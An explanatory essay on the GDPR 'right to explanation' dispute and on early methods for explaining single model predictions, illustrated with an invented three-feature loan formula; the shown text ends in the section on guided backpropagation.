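# The European right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the research on explaining single predictions that followed it

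## Automated decisions and what it means to explain one

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. She wanted to know how the score was calculated, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

Banks, insurers, employers and public offices use software to make or prepare decisions about people. In Europe, the main law on these decisions is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which governs personal data in general and has applied since 25 May 2018. Some readers found in it a "right to explanation", a right to learn why an automated decision about oneself came out as it did. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the text contains one. Over the same years, computer scientists built up a field called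 explainable AI (XAI), which develops and tests methods for making the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Lawyers and computer scientists often mean different things by "explanation".

### From features to a decision

A model, in this setting, is a mathematical function that takes a list of facts about a person, called features, and returns a number. To train a lending model, a developer collects the records of past borrowers, including whether each repaid, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until its outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new applicant a score, often an estimate of the probability of default.

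A lender turns a score into a decision by applying a threshold, which is a business choice about how much default to accept. The lender can move the threshold to turn some refusals into approvals without changing the model.

The oldest models of this kind are simple enough to work out by hand. A scoring system, as defined in *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Hanselle, Heid and colleagues, 2024), adds points for each feature that a case satisfies and compares the total with a threshold. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) traces such systems back at least to criminal justice work in the 1920s. A credit scorecard in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) starts everyone at 385 points. Applicants who have kept more than 95.4% of their credit accounts free of late payment gain 5 points, and those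 at 58.4% or below lose 24. The default rate was 40% in the first group and 90% in the second. Lenders commonly fit such models by logistic regression, a statistical method that finds one weight per feature. They choose it because people can interpret the result, according to *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks for Few-Shot Credit Risk Assessment* (2025).

Now take an invented lender whose model has only three features:

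score = 0.5 × income (in thousands of euros) + 2 × years in job − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant has an income of €30,000, one year in her job and one missed payment.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Years in job | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| **Score** | | | **7** |

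She is 13 points short, so the lender refuses her. Anyone can check the sum by hand. The weights are also the same for everyone, so an extra year in the job adds 2 points to any applicant's score.

That stops being true in a neural network, which consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a non-linear function, such as one that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Income no longer has a single weight, because it enters each unit of the first layer with a different one, and the second layer mixes the results with everything else in the file. An extra year in the job might add 2 points to one applicant's score, add nothing to another's and lower a third's, depending on their incomes and payment records. The lender could print out every weight, of which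 a large network may have billions, but the printout would not help the applicant.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for any function that is too complicated for a human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or that a company keeps secret. Disclosure makes a secret scorecard readable but leaves a deep neural network about as opaque as before.

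### Which decisions the law covers

In the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data is about, and the controller is the body that decides why and how to process the data. In the loan example, the applicant is the data subject and the lender is the controller.

Article 22 of the regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), by the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection, illustrates what counts as solely automated with two online loan applications. In the first, a human decides based on a computer-generated profile. In the second, which is the only solely automated decision, an algorithm decides and the system sends the answer with no meaningful human assessment beforehand. The controller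 cannot avoid the rule by having a clerk routinely approve the results. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than "a token gesture". The Working Party's examples of decisions with significant effects include those on eligibility for credit and access to health services, jobs and university places.

Whether Article 22 applies does not depend on how complicated the model is. Under the guidelines, a speeding fine based purely on evidence from a speed camera is an automated decision. The invented lender's three-term formula therefore comes under Article 22 if nobody reviews the result, as a neural network would. If a loan officer really does weigh a network's score against other evidence, the decision falls outside the article, however opaque the network is.

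### One prediction or the whole model

*Accountability of AI Under the Law*, by Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, says that someone who asks for an explanation of a decision generally wants the reasons for that particular outcome. The paper distinguishes this from explaining how an AI system makes decisions in general, which it compares to giving the rules for baking a cake without referring to any particular cake.

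Researchers in XAI make the same division. A single-prediction, or local, explanation accounts for one output for one input. A whole-model, or global, explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, give two examples from lending. "The loan was rejected due to a low income" is a local explanation, and a rule that every applicant with an income above €100,000 gets a loan is a global one. They think the legal interest at stake determines which kind is needed. A rejected applicant wants to know about her own case, while someone judging whether a product is safe may need an explanation of the whole model.

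For the invented lender, the global explanation is the formula together with the threshold. The local explanation is less obvious than it looks. Doshi-Velez and colleagues hold that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions, and in the loan example a different feature matters most for each.

- What were the main factors? By size, income comes first with 15 points.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Take the missed payment, the only thing that counted against the applicant. Without it she scores 17, and the lender still refuses her.
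- Why did a similar-looking case come out differently? Suppose another applicant also earns €30,000 and has missed one payment, but has been in the job for eight years. He scores 21 and gets the loan, so the difference lies entirely in years in the job.

A lender could truthfully give any of these answers, but each would leave the applicant with a rather different idea of why she was refused.

### Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

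The lender can produce either kind of explanation in two ways. The first is to use an interpretable model, one whose calculation a person can follow directly. The loan formula is one example, and a small decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, is another. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) uses the example of a tree, where the lender traces the applicant's path through it and reports that path. The tree has to stay small, because one with ten thousand branches is no easier to understand than a network.

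The other route is a post-hoc explanation. The lender keeps the complicated model and, after training, applies a separate method to explain its outputs. LIME and SHAP are the best-known such methods.

Whether a lender needs a complicated model depends partly on whether a simpler one would be less accurate. Douglas assumes that more complex models tend to be more accurate, so more readable models tend to perform worse. Rudin says it is a myth that this trade-off must exist. She argues that on structured data with meaningful features, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once someone has prepared the data properly. In her project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results and rework the data brought much larger gains. Her other main example is COMPAS,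 a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She says it is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes.

Rudin's argument applies to lending about as well as it applies anywhere, because a credit file is a table of meaningful features. She grants that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. Her claim is only about what is often the case, so a lender would have to build both an interpretable model and a black box to find out whether it holds for its own data.

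### An explanation can convince and be wrong

An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is produced separately and may not match the calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case in this situation.

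Suppose the lender's formula were hidden and a post-hoc method attributed the applicant's refusal to her living in a poor district. District correlates with income, so a rule based on district might reproduce most of the lender's decisions, and many people would find it easy to believe. The explanation would still be false, because the formula has no term for the address. An explanation can therefore match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produces them. Rudin gives an example from the recidivism data she has worked with, where age and criminal history correlate with race, so an explanation that cites race could mimic the predictions of a model that never uses it.

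An explanation can help its users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighted words look sensible, and they would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either, because anyone who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a 2020 paper that also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

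Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never be perfectly faithful, because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and she concludes that one cannot trust it. Jacovi and Goldberg start from nearly the same premise, that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, but reach a milder conclusion. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and to establish for which models and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. They do not exempt models that merely have a reputation for being interpretable. For example, researchers had regarded attention mechanisms, the parts of a network that weight some pieces of the input above others, as inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on this.

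For a single refused applicant, Rudin's objection is the harder one to answer. An explanation method that is right nine times out of ten is little use to her unless someone can tell her whether it is right in her case. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal would solve this problem only in its most demanding form, which requires a measure of confidence for each explanation.

### Four purposes of an explanation

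How faithful an explanation must be depends on its purpose. If the applicant only wants to understand what happened, a short, readable explanation that does not mislead her is enough, such as "Your income added 15 points, your year in the job added 2, the missed payment took away 10, and we require 20."

Or she may want to contest the decision. Where the GDPR allows a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or because the person has consented, Article 22 gives her the right to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the outcome. To contest it, she needs grounds: a wrong fact, a factor the lender should not have used, or a similar case that went the other way. Say the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name. She can have it removed, and her score rises to 17, which still means a refusal. If the explanation had named the missed payment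 as *the* reason, she would have entered a dispute that she could win and still be refused the loan. Contesting a decision also requires the most faithful explanation, because she cannot object to a forbidden factor if the explanation leaves it out.

A person who wants a different outcome next time needs to know what to change. With everything else the same, the applicant would reach 20 points with an income of €56,000 or with seven and a half years in her job. This is practical advice, but it has no bearing on whether the refusal was fair, and it holds only while the lender keeps the same formula and threshold.

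The fourth purpose is to help someone, usually a developer, an auditor or a regulator, find faults in the model. Rudin warns that a post-hoc explanation can make this harder, since there are then two models to troubleshoot. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one prediction can miss a fault that affects others. If the lender's database recorded an unknown length of employment as 99 years, every applicant with that gap in their file would get 198 points and the loan, whatever their income and almost whatever their payment record. The refused applicant's explanation would be correct but would contain no trace of the error. To find it, someone would have to look at the whole formula alongside the data, or at explanations for approved applicants, who have little reason to ask for one.

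## How the right entered European law and why lawyers disputed it, 1978 to 2018

France gave people a right to the reasoning behind automated decisions almost forty years before the GDPR. Its data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from judging anyone's conduct on the basis of a computerised personality profile, and barred public offices and companies from relying on such a profile alone. Under Article 3, everyone could know and contest the information and reasoning (*raisonnements*) used in automated processing when the results were held against them. This wording ties the right to an existing result that affects a particular person, a point on which later European texts were vaguer.

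In October 1995 the European Union adopted Directive 95/46/EC, which extended a version of these rules to all member states. Its drafters had worried in 1992 that the output of sophisticated software would have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" (quoted in Casey, 2018, *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*). Article 15 of the Directive gave people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects "based solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for contracts the person had asked for and for decisions authorised by law. The only safeguard it named for the contract exception was a chance for the person to "put his point of view". Article 12(a) separately let anyone ask a controller for "knowledge of the logic involved" in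 the automatic processing of their data, at least where Article 15 applied.

A directive leaves each member state to write the rules into its own law, and the states did so differently. Few people seem to have used the right to know the logic behind automated decisions, and after more than twenty years courts had hardly clarified what the right required.

### What the GDPR grants, and where

The GDPR replaced the Directive with a single text that applies directly in every member state. It has 99 articles, which are binding, and a preamble of 173 numbered recitals, in which the legislators give their reasons. The dispute was about a few passages in this text.

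| Provision | What the person gets | Decisive words | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) | Notice from the controller, without having to ask | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Yes |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The same information on request | The same words | Yes |
| Article 22(1) | Protection from solely automated decisions with serious effects | "the right not to be subject to" | Yes |
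| Article 22(3) | Safeguards where a contract or consent permits such a decision | "at least" human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to contest | Yes |
| Recital 71 | The same safeguards and one more | "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" | No |

Article 13 applies when the controller collects the data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets them elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau. All three information rights also cover the "significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for her.

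Most of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions came from the 1995 Data Protection Directive. *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making* (Cotogni, 2024) identifies the additions as the word "meaningful", the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and the duty to notify people even if they have not asked. The GDPR also loosened one restriction by adding explicit consent to the grounds on which a controller may automate a decision.

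The word "explanation", in the sense that matters here, occurs only in Recital 71. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but the Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital "cannot in itself constitute" a legal rule. A refused loan applicant therefore can't sue on Recital 71 alone, as she could if the wording were in Article 22(3). She must base her claim on an article and can use the recital only to argue about what that article means.

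The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. In November 2013 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed an amendment to the article on automated decisions, with binding safeguards that included assessment by a human and "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The amendment was also stricter because it would have covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. In its draft of December 2014, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, left the explanation out of the article and suggested putting it in a recital, as the final text did.

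In the Parliament's draft, "such assessment" plainly means the assessment by a human, so the explanation would have been of what the human reviewer decided. Recital 71 refers to human *intervention* instead, which makes it unclear what "such assessment" means. One paper in the dispute quotes the phrase from the recital with "[algorithmic]" inserted, and another quotes it from the Parliament's draft with "[human]" inserted. Anyone relying on the recital for an account of how the machine reached its result would need a court to prefer the "[algorithmic]" reading.

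### Goodman and Flaxman's claim

The bracketed "[algorithmic]" comes from *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016), a short paper that two Oxford researchers wrote for computer scientists. The paper gave the right its popular name, and machine learning researchers later cited it widely.

Their abstract became more cautious with each revision. In the first version, of June 2016, they wrote that the law "will" create a right to explanation. They changed this to "will also effectively create" later that year, and to "may also effectively create" in the version that *AI Magazine* published in 2017. The earlier abstract described a right to ask about any algorithmic decision "made about" a user, but the final version limited it to a decision that "significantly affects them", which is closer to Article 22.

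The legal basis changed too. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, point out that the conference version based this argument on Recital 71, while the later version based it on Articles 13 and 14 instead, presumably because a recital cannot impose a requirement. Neither version has more than a few sentences on the legal question. Goodman and Flaxman describe the GDPR as, on the surface, merely reaffirming a right to explanation that the Directive already contained. In their view, the GDPR put more force behind that right because it has direct effect in every member state, applies to foreign companies, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

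Goodman and Flaxman wanted explanations largely because they saw no good way to prevent discrimination by restricting the data. The GDPR limits decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnic origin. A lender can get around a limit on the explicit entry for ethnicity by getting much the same information from a postcode, but a limit on everything correlated with ethnicity may leave the lender with no useful data. Goodman and Flaxman also simulate a lender who harms a minority that is just as creditworthy as everyone else. In their datasets of 500 people, everybody has a 95% chance of repaying. The cautious lender approves people only if the 95% confidence interval for their estimated chance of repaying lies entirely above 90%. When non-white people make up less than 30% of the population, there are too few of them to produce a narrow enough interval, so the lender refuses them all.

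They suggest that an adequate explanation would at least show "how input features relate to predictions". Their sample questions are whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant and which features matter most. Both questions are about the whole model, although the abstract refers to an explanation of a decision. Much of the press missed this difference, but it became the main subject of the reply.

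### Two distinctions

That reply, also from Oxford, was *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (2017). In it, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi classify explanations by content and by timing. An explanation of system functionality covers how a system works in general: its purpose, the kinds of data it uses, its criteria or decision tree. An explanation of a specific decision covers why one person got a particular result, including how the system weighted the features in her case. For timing, they distinguish explanations given before a decision (*ex ante*) from those given after it (*ex post*).

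They argue that a controller can explain only the system before a decision is made, because there is no decision yet to explain. Afterwards, it can explain the system or the decision. The popular "right to explanation" is a right to be told why a specific decision was made, after it has been made. They deny that the GDPR grants this right, but they do find a right to general information about the system, which they call a "right to be informed".

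Selbst and Powles first dispute the distinctions, then the legal argument. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A person who has a complete explanation of the system and knows her own data can therefore work out the decision about her, before or after the lender makes it. If the invented lender of the previous section published its formula and its threshold of 20, the applicant could calculate that she would score 7 and be refused, and see which terms kept her below the threshold.

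Wachter and colleagues concede that full disclosure of a simple model can also explain its specific decisions. Selbst and Powles extend this point to complex models, where it is weaker. With a network's full weights, a loan applicant could in principle compute that the lender will refuse her, but the computation would not give her a reason she could understand. Selbst and Powles also deny that there are any "case-specific decision rules", since one model decides all cases. The same function does apply to every applicant, but in a network a feature's contribution still varies between applicants, and an explanation of a specific decision would have to report that contribution.

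Neither side thinks that the GDPR requires a complete explanation of a system, so the disagreement is about partial ones. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, truthfully, "We consider your income, your years in your job and your missed payments." This is information about system functionality, and it doesn't tell her why she was refused. Selbst and Powles reply that it isn't "meaningful" either. Under the functional test they propose, a person without technical training must be able to do something with the information, such as contest the decision or recognise that she has a discrimination claim. They argue that an explanation that passes this test will inevitably tell the applicant about her own case.

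Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They read Articles 13 to 15 and Article 22 as one system that gives people a right to "legibility", which combines transparency and comprehensibility. The right covers both an algorithm's architecture and its implementation, meaning how the controller uses it. On this reading, the controller owes more than a general description of the model.

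The functional test seems the better reading of "meaningful", because the word would otherwise add little to the Directive's "knowledge of the logic involved". But the standard is loose. Selbst and Powles do not want to require controllers even to list the main factors in a decision, because this might rule out neural networks that someone could usefully explain in another way. A lender trying to comply would know what the explanation must achieve but very little about what to include.

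### The recital and the missing words

Wachter and colleagues then examine each possible legal basis, beginning with Article 22. They first argue that Article 22(3) clearly lists the minimum safeguards and that an explanation is not among them. Recital 71 therefore has no ambiguity to resolve and cannot add an explanation to the list. In support, they appeal to the rule of law, arguing that a regulator should not fine a company for breaching a duty that nobody has spelled out, so the legal basis of a right must be "beyond doubt" before anyone enforces it.

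Selbst and Powles agree that Article 22 alone does not establish the right, but they object to inferring from its silence that no such right exists. The list in Article 22(3) is open, since it begins with "at least", and the controller must take "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights. Recital 71 helps to determine which measures are suitable. Wachter and colleagues accept that a court could one day read "suitable measures" to include an explanation. Their rule-of-law argument would also count against many other loosely worded duties to which the GDPR attaches fines. Malgieri and Comandé's systematic reading gives the recital a larger role, using it to interpret the articles together.

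Wachter and colleagues also argue that the legislators deliberately left the right to an explanation out of the binding text. They point out that the Parliament proposed a binding right, the Council moved it to a recital, and the negotiators adopted the Council's arrangement. Selbst and Powles call this history inconclusive because negotiators made and rejected many proposals, and failing to agree on an addition to the Directive's text isn't the same as deciding against it. They also think the negotiators may have left explanation out of Article 22 because Articles 12 to 15 already provided for it.

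Wachter and colleagues have the stronger case here. The drafters moved a specific phrase from a binding part of the law to a non-binding part, and it is hard to think of a reason except to make it non-binding. But this only shows what happened to Article 22, not what the legislators meant by "meaningful information" in the other articles.

### Notice before the decision, access after it

Wachter and colleagues argue that the notice required by Articles 13 and 14 can describe only the system, because there is usually no decision yet when it is due. The controller must give notice when it collects the data, or within a month if the data come from a third party. Wachter and colleagues add that these articles refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but not to paragraph 3, which contains the safeguards, so one cannot combine the notice with the safeguards to create a right to explanation.

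Selbst and Powles again answer that the system is deterministic, so a controller that can explain it when obtaining the data can use the same data to explain how it will treat the person. They also observe that none of the three articles mentions the time of the decision. Their reply works well for a lender that scores an application within seconds of receiving it. But Wachter and colleagues are surely right that the notice can only be general when a company collects data now and makes a decision years later with a model it has not yet built.

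Article 15 is harder for Wachter and colleagues to address, because a person may ask for access at any time, including after a refusal. They therefore rely on its wording. They argue that Article 15(1)(h) repeats the language of Articles 13 and 14, so it should have the same meaning. "Envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and a controller would not normally be asked to envisage the consequences of a decision it has already taken. The German version uses *angestrebte*, meaning the consequences the controller is aiming for, which also suggests a description of the system's purpose. Finally, if the legislators had meant an explanation of the decision, they could have said so, as they did in Recital 71.

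Selbst and Powles consider this circular, because Wachter and colleagues gave the words a narrow meaning in Articles 13 and 14 on the basis of timing and then carried it over to an article where the timing problem does not arise. They also compare translations. Where the English has "meaningful", the French has *utiles* and the Dutch *nuttige*, both of which mean "useful", while the German *aussagekräftige* is closer to "informative". A description that the applicant cannot use would not satisfy the French or Dutch wording.

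They offer two readings of "envisaged consequences" and do not choose between them. The phrase may refer only to what happens as a result, such as whether the applicant gets the loan and at what interest rate. Or it may qualify the rest of the provision, so that the controller must give each data subject a tailored explanation of how the logic treats them. Textual arguments of this kind can support either side, so a court would have to choose.

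### National practice and trade secrets

Wachter and colleagues argue that the narrow reading was also the traditional one, citing how member states had applied the Directive. In France and the United Kingdom, a controller had to disclose the factors behind a decision but did not have to fully disclose the weight of each. In January 2014, Germany's highest civil court ruled that a claimant against SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, was entitled to know which data had gone into her score. SCHUFA could keep the formula, the weights, the statistical values and the comparison groups as trade secrets.

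For the invented lender, this would mean naming income, years in the job and missed payments but withholding the 0.5, the 2 and the −10. The applicant could check that her income was right and that the missed payment was hers, but she could not find out that clearing it would still leave her below the threshold.

The German evidence is mixed. The SCHUFA court did not rule on automated decisions, because it found that a human had made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied evidence for it. German law also gave people a right to know the "logical structure" of the processing and a separate right to have the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision explained. Wachter and colleagues take the second right as evidence for their reading, because German legislators would not have needed it if "logic involved" already covered the reasons for a decision. The provision also shows that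 a legislature could write such a right in a sentence, and Germans had it for years before the GDPR. The Austrian data protection authority once suggested that a person could learn the criteria and their weights, but it was discussing a request that the complainant had not made, and it said that trade secrets might limit the answer.

Selbst and Powles give this history little weight because, they say, it consists mainly of non-binding German and Austrian interpretations of a little-used law that the GDPR repealed. They also call it "unfathomable" that the GDPR could protect people less than the Directive had. But Wachter and colleagues compared the GDPR with some national laws based on the Directive, rather than with the Directive itself, and the comparison with Germany's law is fair if one accepts their reading of the GDPR.

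Wachter and colleagues' critics have the stronger argument on trade secrets. Wachter and colleagues expect companies to use trade secrets to curtail even the limited right that the GDPR grants, and cite Recitals 47 and 63. Selbst and Powles find it striking that Wachter and colleagues give these recitals weight after dismissing Recital 71 because it is a recital. Malgieri and Comandé acknowledge that trade secrets may limit access but read the law as generally favoring data protection rights. The Directive's recital on the subject already stated that such considerations must not result in "the data subject being refused all information", and Recital 63 of the GDPR keeps that limit, so a lender could withhold some information but not all of it.

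### How few decisions the right would cover

Even an undisputed right would apply only to the decisions that Article 22 covers, which are solely automated ones. Wachter and colleagues fear that a company could avoid the article by giving a human a nominal part in the process. Malgieri and Comandé would prevent this by counting such decisions as solely automated. Selbst and Powles consider the loophole implausible because it would leave the provisions with almost no purpose.

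It was also unclear whether the "right not to be subject to" a decision in Article 22(1) was a prohibition, which the controller must respect without being asked, or a right to object, which takes effect only when somebody uses it. Under a prohibition, the lender needs a contract, a law or the applicant's consent before it may automate her refusal. If she only has a right to object, the lender may automate the refusal until she objects. In *Do Algorithms Rule the World?*, Maja Brkan argued for the prohibition, partly because a right that people must exercise themselves could disadvantage them.

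### A remedy that may not help

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale doubt that the right is worth this effort. They agree that the law on when a person can demand an explanation is restrictive and unclear. They also argue that, even if a court ruled generously, the explanations computer scientists know how to produce may not be the "meaningful information" the law refers to. They distinguish model-centric from subject-centric explanations, roughly the global and local kinds. Open Rights Group notes in *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* that this broadly matches the division between systems and decisions. Edwards and Veale think subject-centric explanations are more promising for someone seeking a remedy, but expect them to struggle when the data are very complex.

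They worry more about a "transparency fallacy", in which a right on paper may give the impression that people can protect themselves, when most have neither the time nor the expertise to do so. They observe in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) that individual rights in privacy law have historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. That person must find out that a decision was automated, ask about it, understand the answer and then act on it.

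They prefer parts of the GDPR that do not depend on the refused applicant. One is the data protection impact assessment, which requires a controller to examine the risks of certain kinds of processing before the processing starts. Others are privacy by design and certification schemes. An impact assessment could uncover the hypothetical lender's database error, which no answer to the applicant would reveal.

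This is a strong argument against relying on explanations alone, but hardly a reason to do without them. An impact assessment is meant to detect faults in the system, so it will not reveal that a missed payment on an applicant's record belongs to a stranger with the same name. Only the applicant can recognize that mistake, and she needs to be told that the payment affected the decision.

Edwards and Veale also point to a newer right in French administrative law that is much more definite than the GDPR's. Under an act of 2016 and a decree of March 2017, a person can ask a French public body how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about her, which data it used and where they came from, and which parameters and, where appropriate, weights it applied *to her situation*. The right also covers decisions that a human takes with an algorithm's help. It therefore avoids two of the main problems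 with the GDPR's text, though it applies only to public administration.

### The regulators' guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the national data protection regulators, published draft guidelines in October 2017 and a final version in February 2018. The regulators ruled out token human review. They also decided that Article 22(1) "establishes a general prohibition", as Brkan had argued, and the Court of Justice later took the same view.

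The Working Party's guidelines were less clear about explanation. Companies should find "simple ways" to tell a person the rationale or criteria behind a decision (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), but need not disclose the full algorithm. The final version adds that the information must be comprehensive enough for the person to understand the *reasons* for the decision. The Working Party also wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis". All of this supports Selbst and Powles's position.

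Yet the same guidelines describe Article 15, on which a refused applicant would rely, as a right to information about envisaged consequences rather than to an explanation of a particular decision. The draft was equally clear, and Selbst and Powles acknowledge in a footnote that it offers some support to Wachter and colleagues. Under the final version, applicants should receive the factors and their weights "on an aggregate level", which goes beyond the old German practice but does not extend to an applicant's own case. In the Working Party's example of a refused loan, the lender gives the main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it is relevant, but no weights or threshold.

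Casey nevertheless thought that the guidelines had settled the dispute. Regulators could now impose very large fines, so companies would in practice have to follow the regulators' interpretation, and he thought this amounted to an "unambiguous" right to explanation. But he grants in the same abstract that the right may not require "a complete individualized explanation", and Wachter and colleagues had said more or less the same. He was right that companies would take the regulators seriously, but wrong, or at least premature, in thinking that this settled the law, since guidelines do not bind a court.

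### The position in May 2018

When the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, the new European Data Protection Board replaced the Working Party and endorsed its guidelines the same day. By then hardly anyone disputed that a person facing a solely automated decision could demand meaningful information about the logic, or that Recital 71 could not by itself create any further right. Wachter and colleagues accepted a right to an explanation of the system, so their disagreement with Selbst and Powles was narrower than the titles of their papers suggest. The regulators had also made it risky for a company to rely on token human approval of automated decisions.

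It was still unclear whether "the logic involved" included the reasons for one person's result, and how much a company could withhold as a trade secret. A lender that used a neural network with no human reviewer knew it owed each refused applicant meaningful information, but no court had said whether that meant describing the model or explaining the individual refusal. The Court of Justice did not answer that question until 2025, in the case of the Austrian phone customer.

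## How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction, 2013 to 2017

By May 2018, a lender with a neural network could download free software for explaining individual refusals, whether or not the law required explanations. Computer scientists had developed the methods over the previous five years. The earliest came from image recognition, where researchers wanted to know what their networks had learned rather than to explain decisions to applicants.

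### The gradient map

An image network takes the brightness values of pixels as its features and outputs a score for each class in a list, such as "husky" or "guitar". In 2012 one such network reached an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, while the runner-up's was 26.1%. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, complained that researchers had little insight into why these networks did so well and so had to improve the designs by trial and error. One of their remedies was to cover part of a photograph and see how the output changed. If covering a dog's face makes the score for "dog" collapse, the face mattered to that score.

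Covering works, but it takes a fresh run of the network for every part of the picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, produced a map of the whole image in one pass. They began with a linear model, like the invented lender's formula, in which the size of a feature's weight shows its importance. A deep network has no fixed weight per feature, but close to any one image it behaves approximately like a linear formula:

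S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S is the score for the chosen class, I is any image close to the one being explained, and b is a constant. The vector w is the gradient of the score at the image being explained. It holds one weight for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the score changes if that value changes slightly and the others stay the same. Developers compute these weights by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers. They also use backpropagation in training to adjust the weights inside the network, but for a gradient map they leave those weights unchanged and continue the calculation back to the pixels.

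A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so Simonyan and colleagues take the largest of the three weights, ignoring the sign:

M(i, j) = max over c of |w(i, j, c)|

M(i, j) is the brightness of the map at row i and column j, and c is the colour channel. The result is a saliency map, a heat map showing which pixels the score is most sensitive to.

For every applicant, the gradient of the invented loan formula is 0.5 for income, 2 for years in the job and −10 for missed payments. A gradient map would show these as 0.5, 2 and 10, hiding the fact that missed payments count against the applicant. Unlike pixels, these inputs are also on different scales, so the map wouldn't establish that a missed payment matters twenty times as much as income. The 0.5 is the effect of a thousand euros, and the 10 is the effect of one missed payment.

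Simonyan and colleagues wanted to see what a network had learned about each class and to find objects in photographs without training it on their locations. They entered the method in a 2013 contest for locating objects. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had used location data in training.

### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) wanted only to see what the upper layers of their new image network responded to. The network had no pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping, for instance, only the largest of several neighbouring values. Zeiler and Fergus's method for this, the deconvnet, relied on a record of which values the pooling layers had kept, so it failed to produce recognisable pictures on the new network.

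Their solution was to change how the backward pass treats the non-linear units, which leave a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal back through such a unit only if the unit's input was positive on the way forward. The deconvnet ignores that input and lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation applies both conditions:

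R = R′ × 1(X > 0) × 1(R′ > 0)

R′ is the signal arriving from the layer above, R is the signal passed down, X is the unit's input in the forward pass, and 1(...) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Three units with made-up values show the difference.

| Input on the way forward | Signal from above | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
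| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

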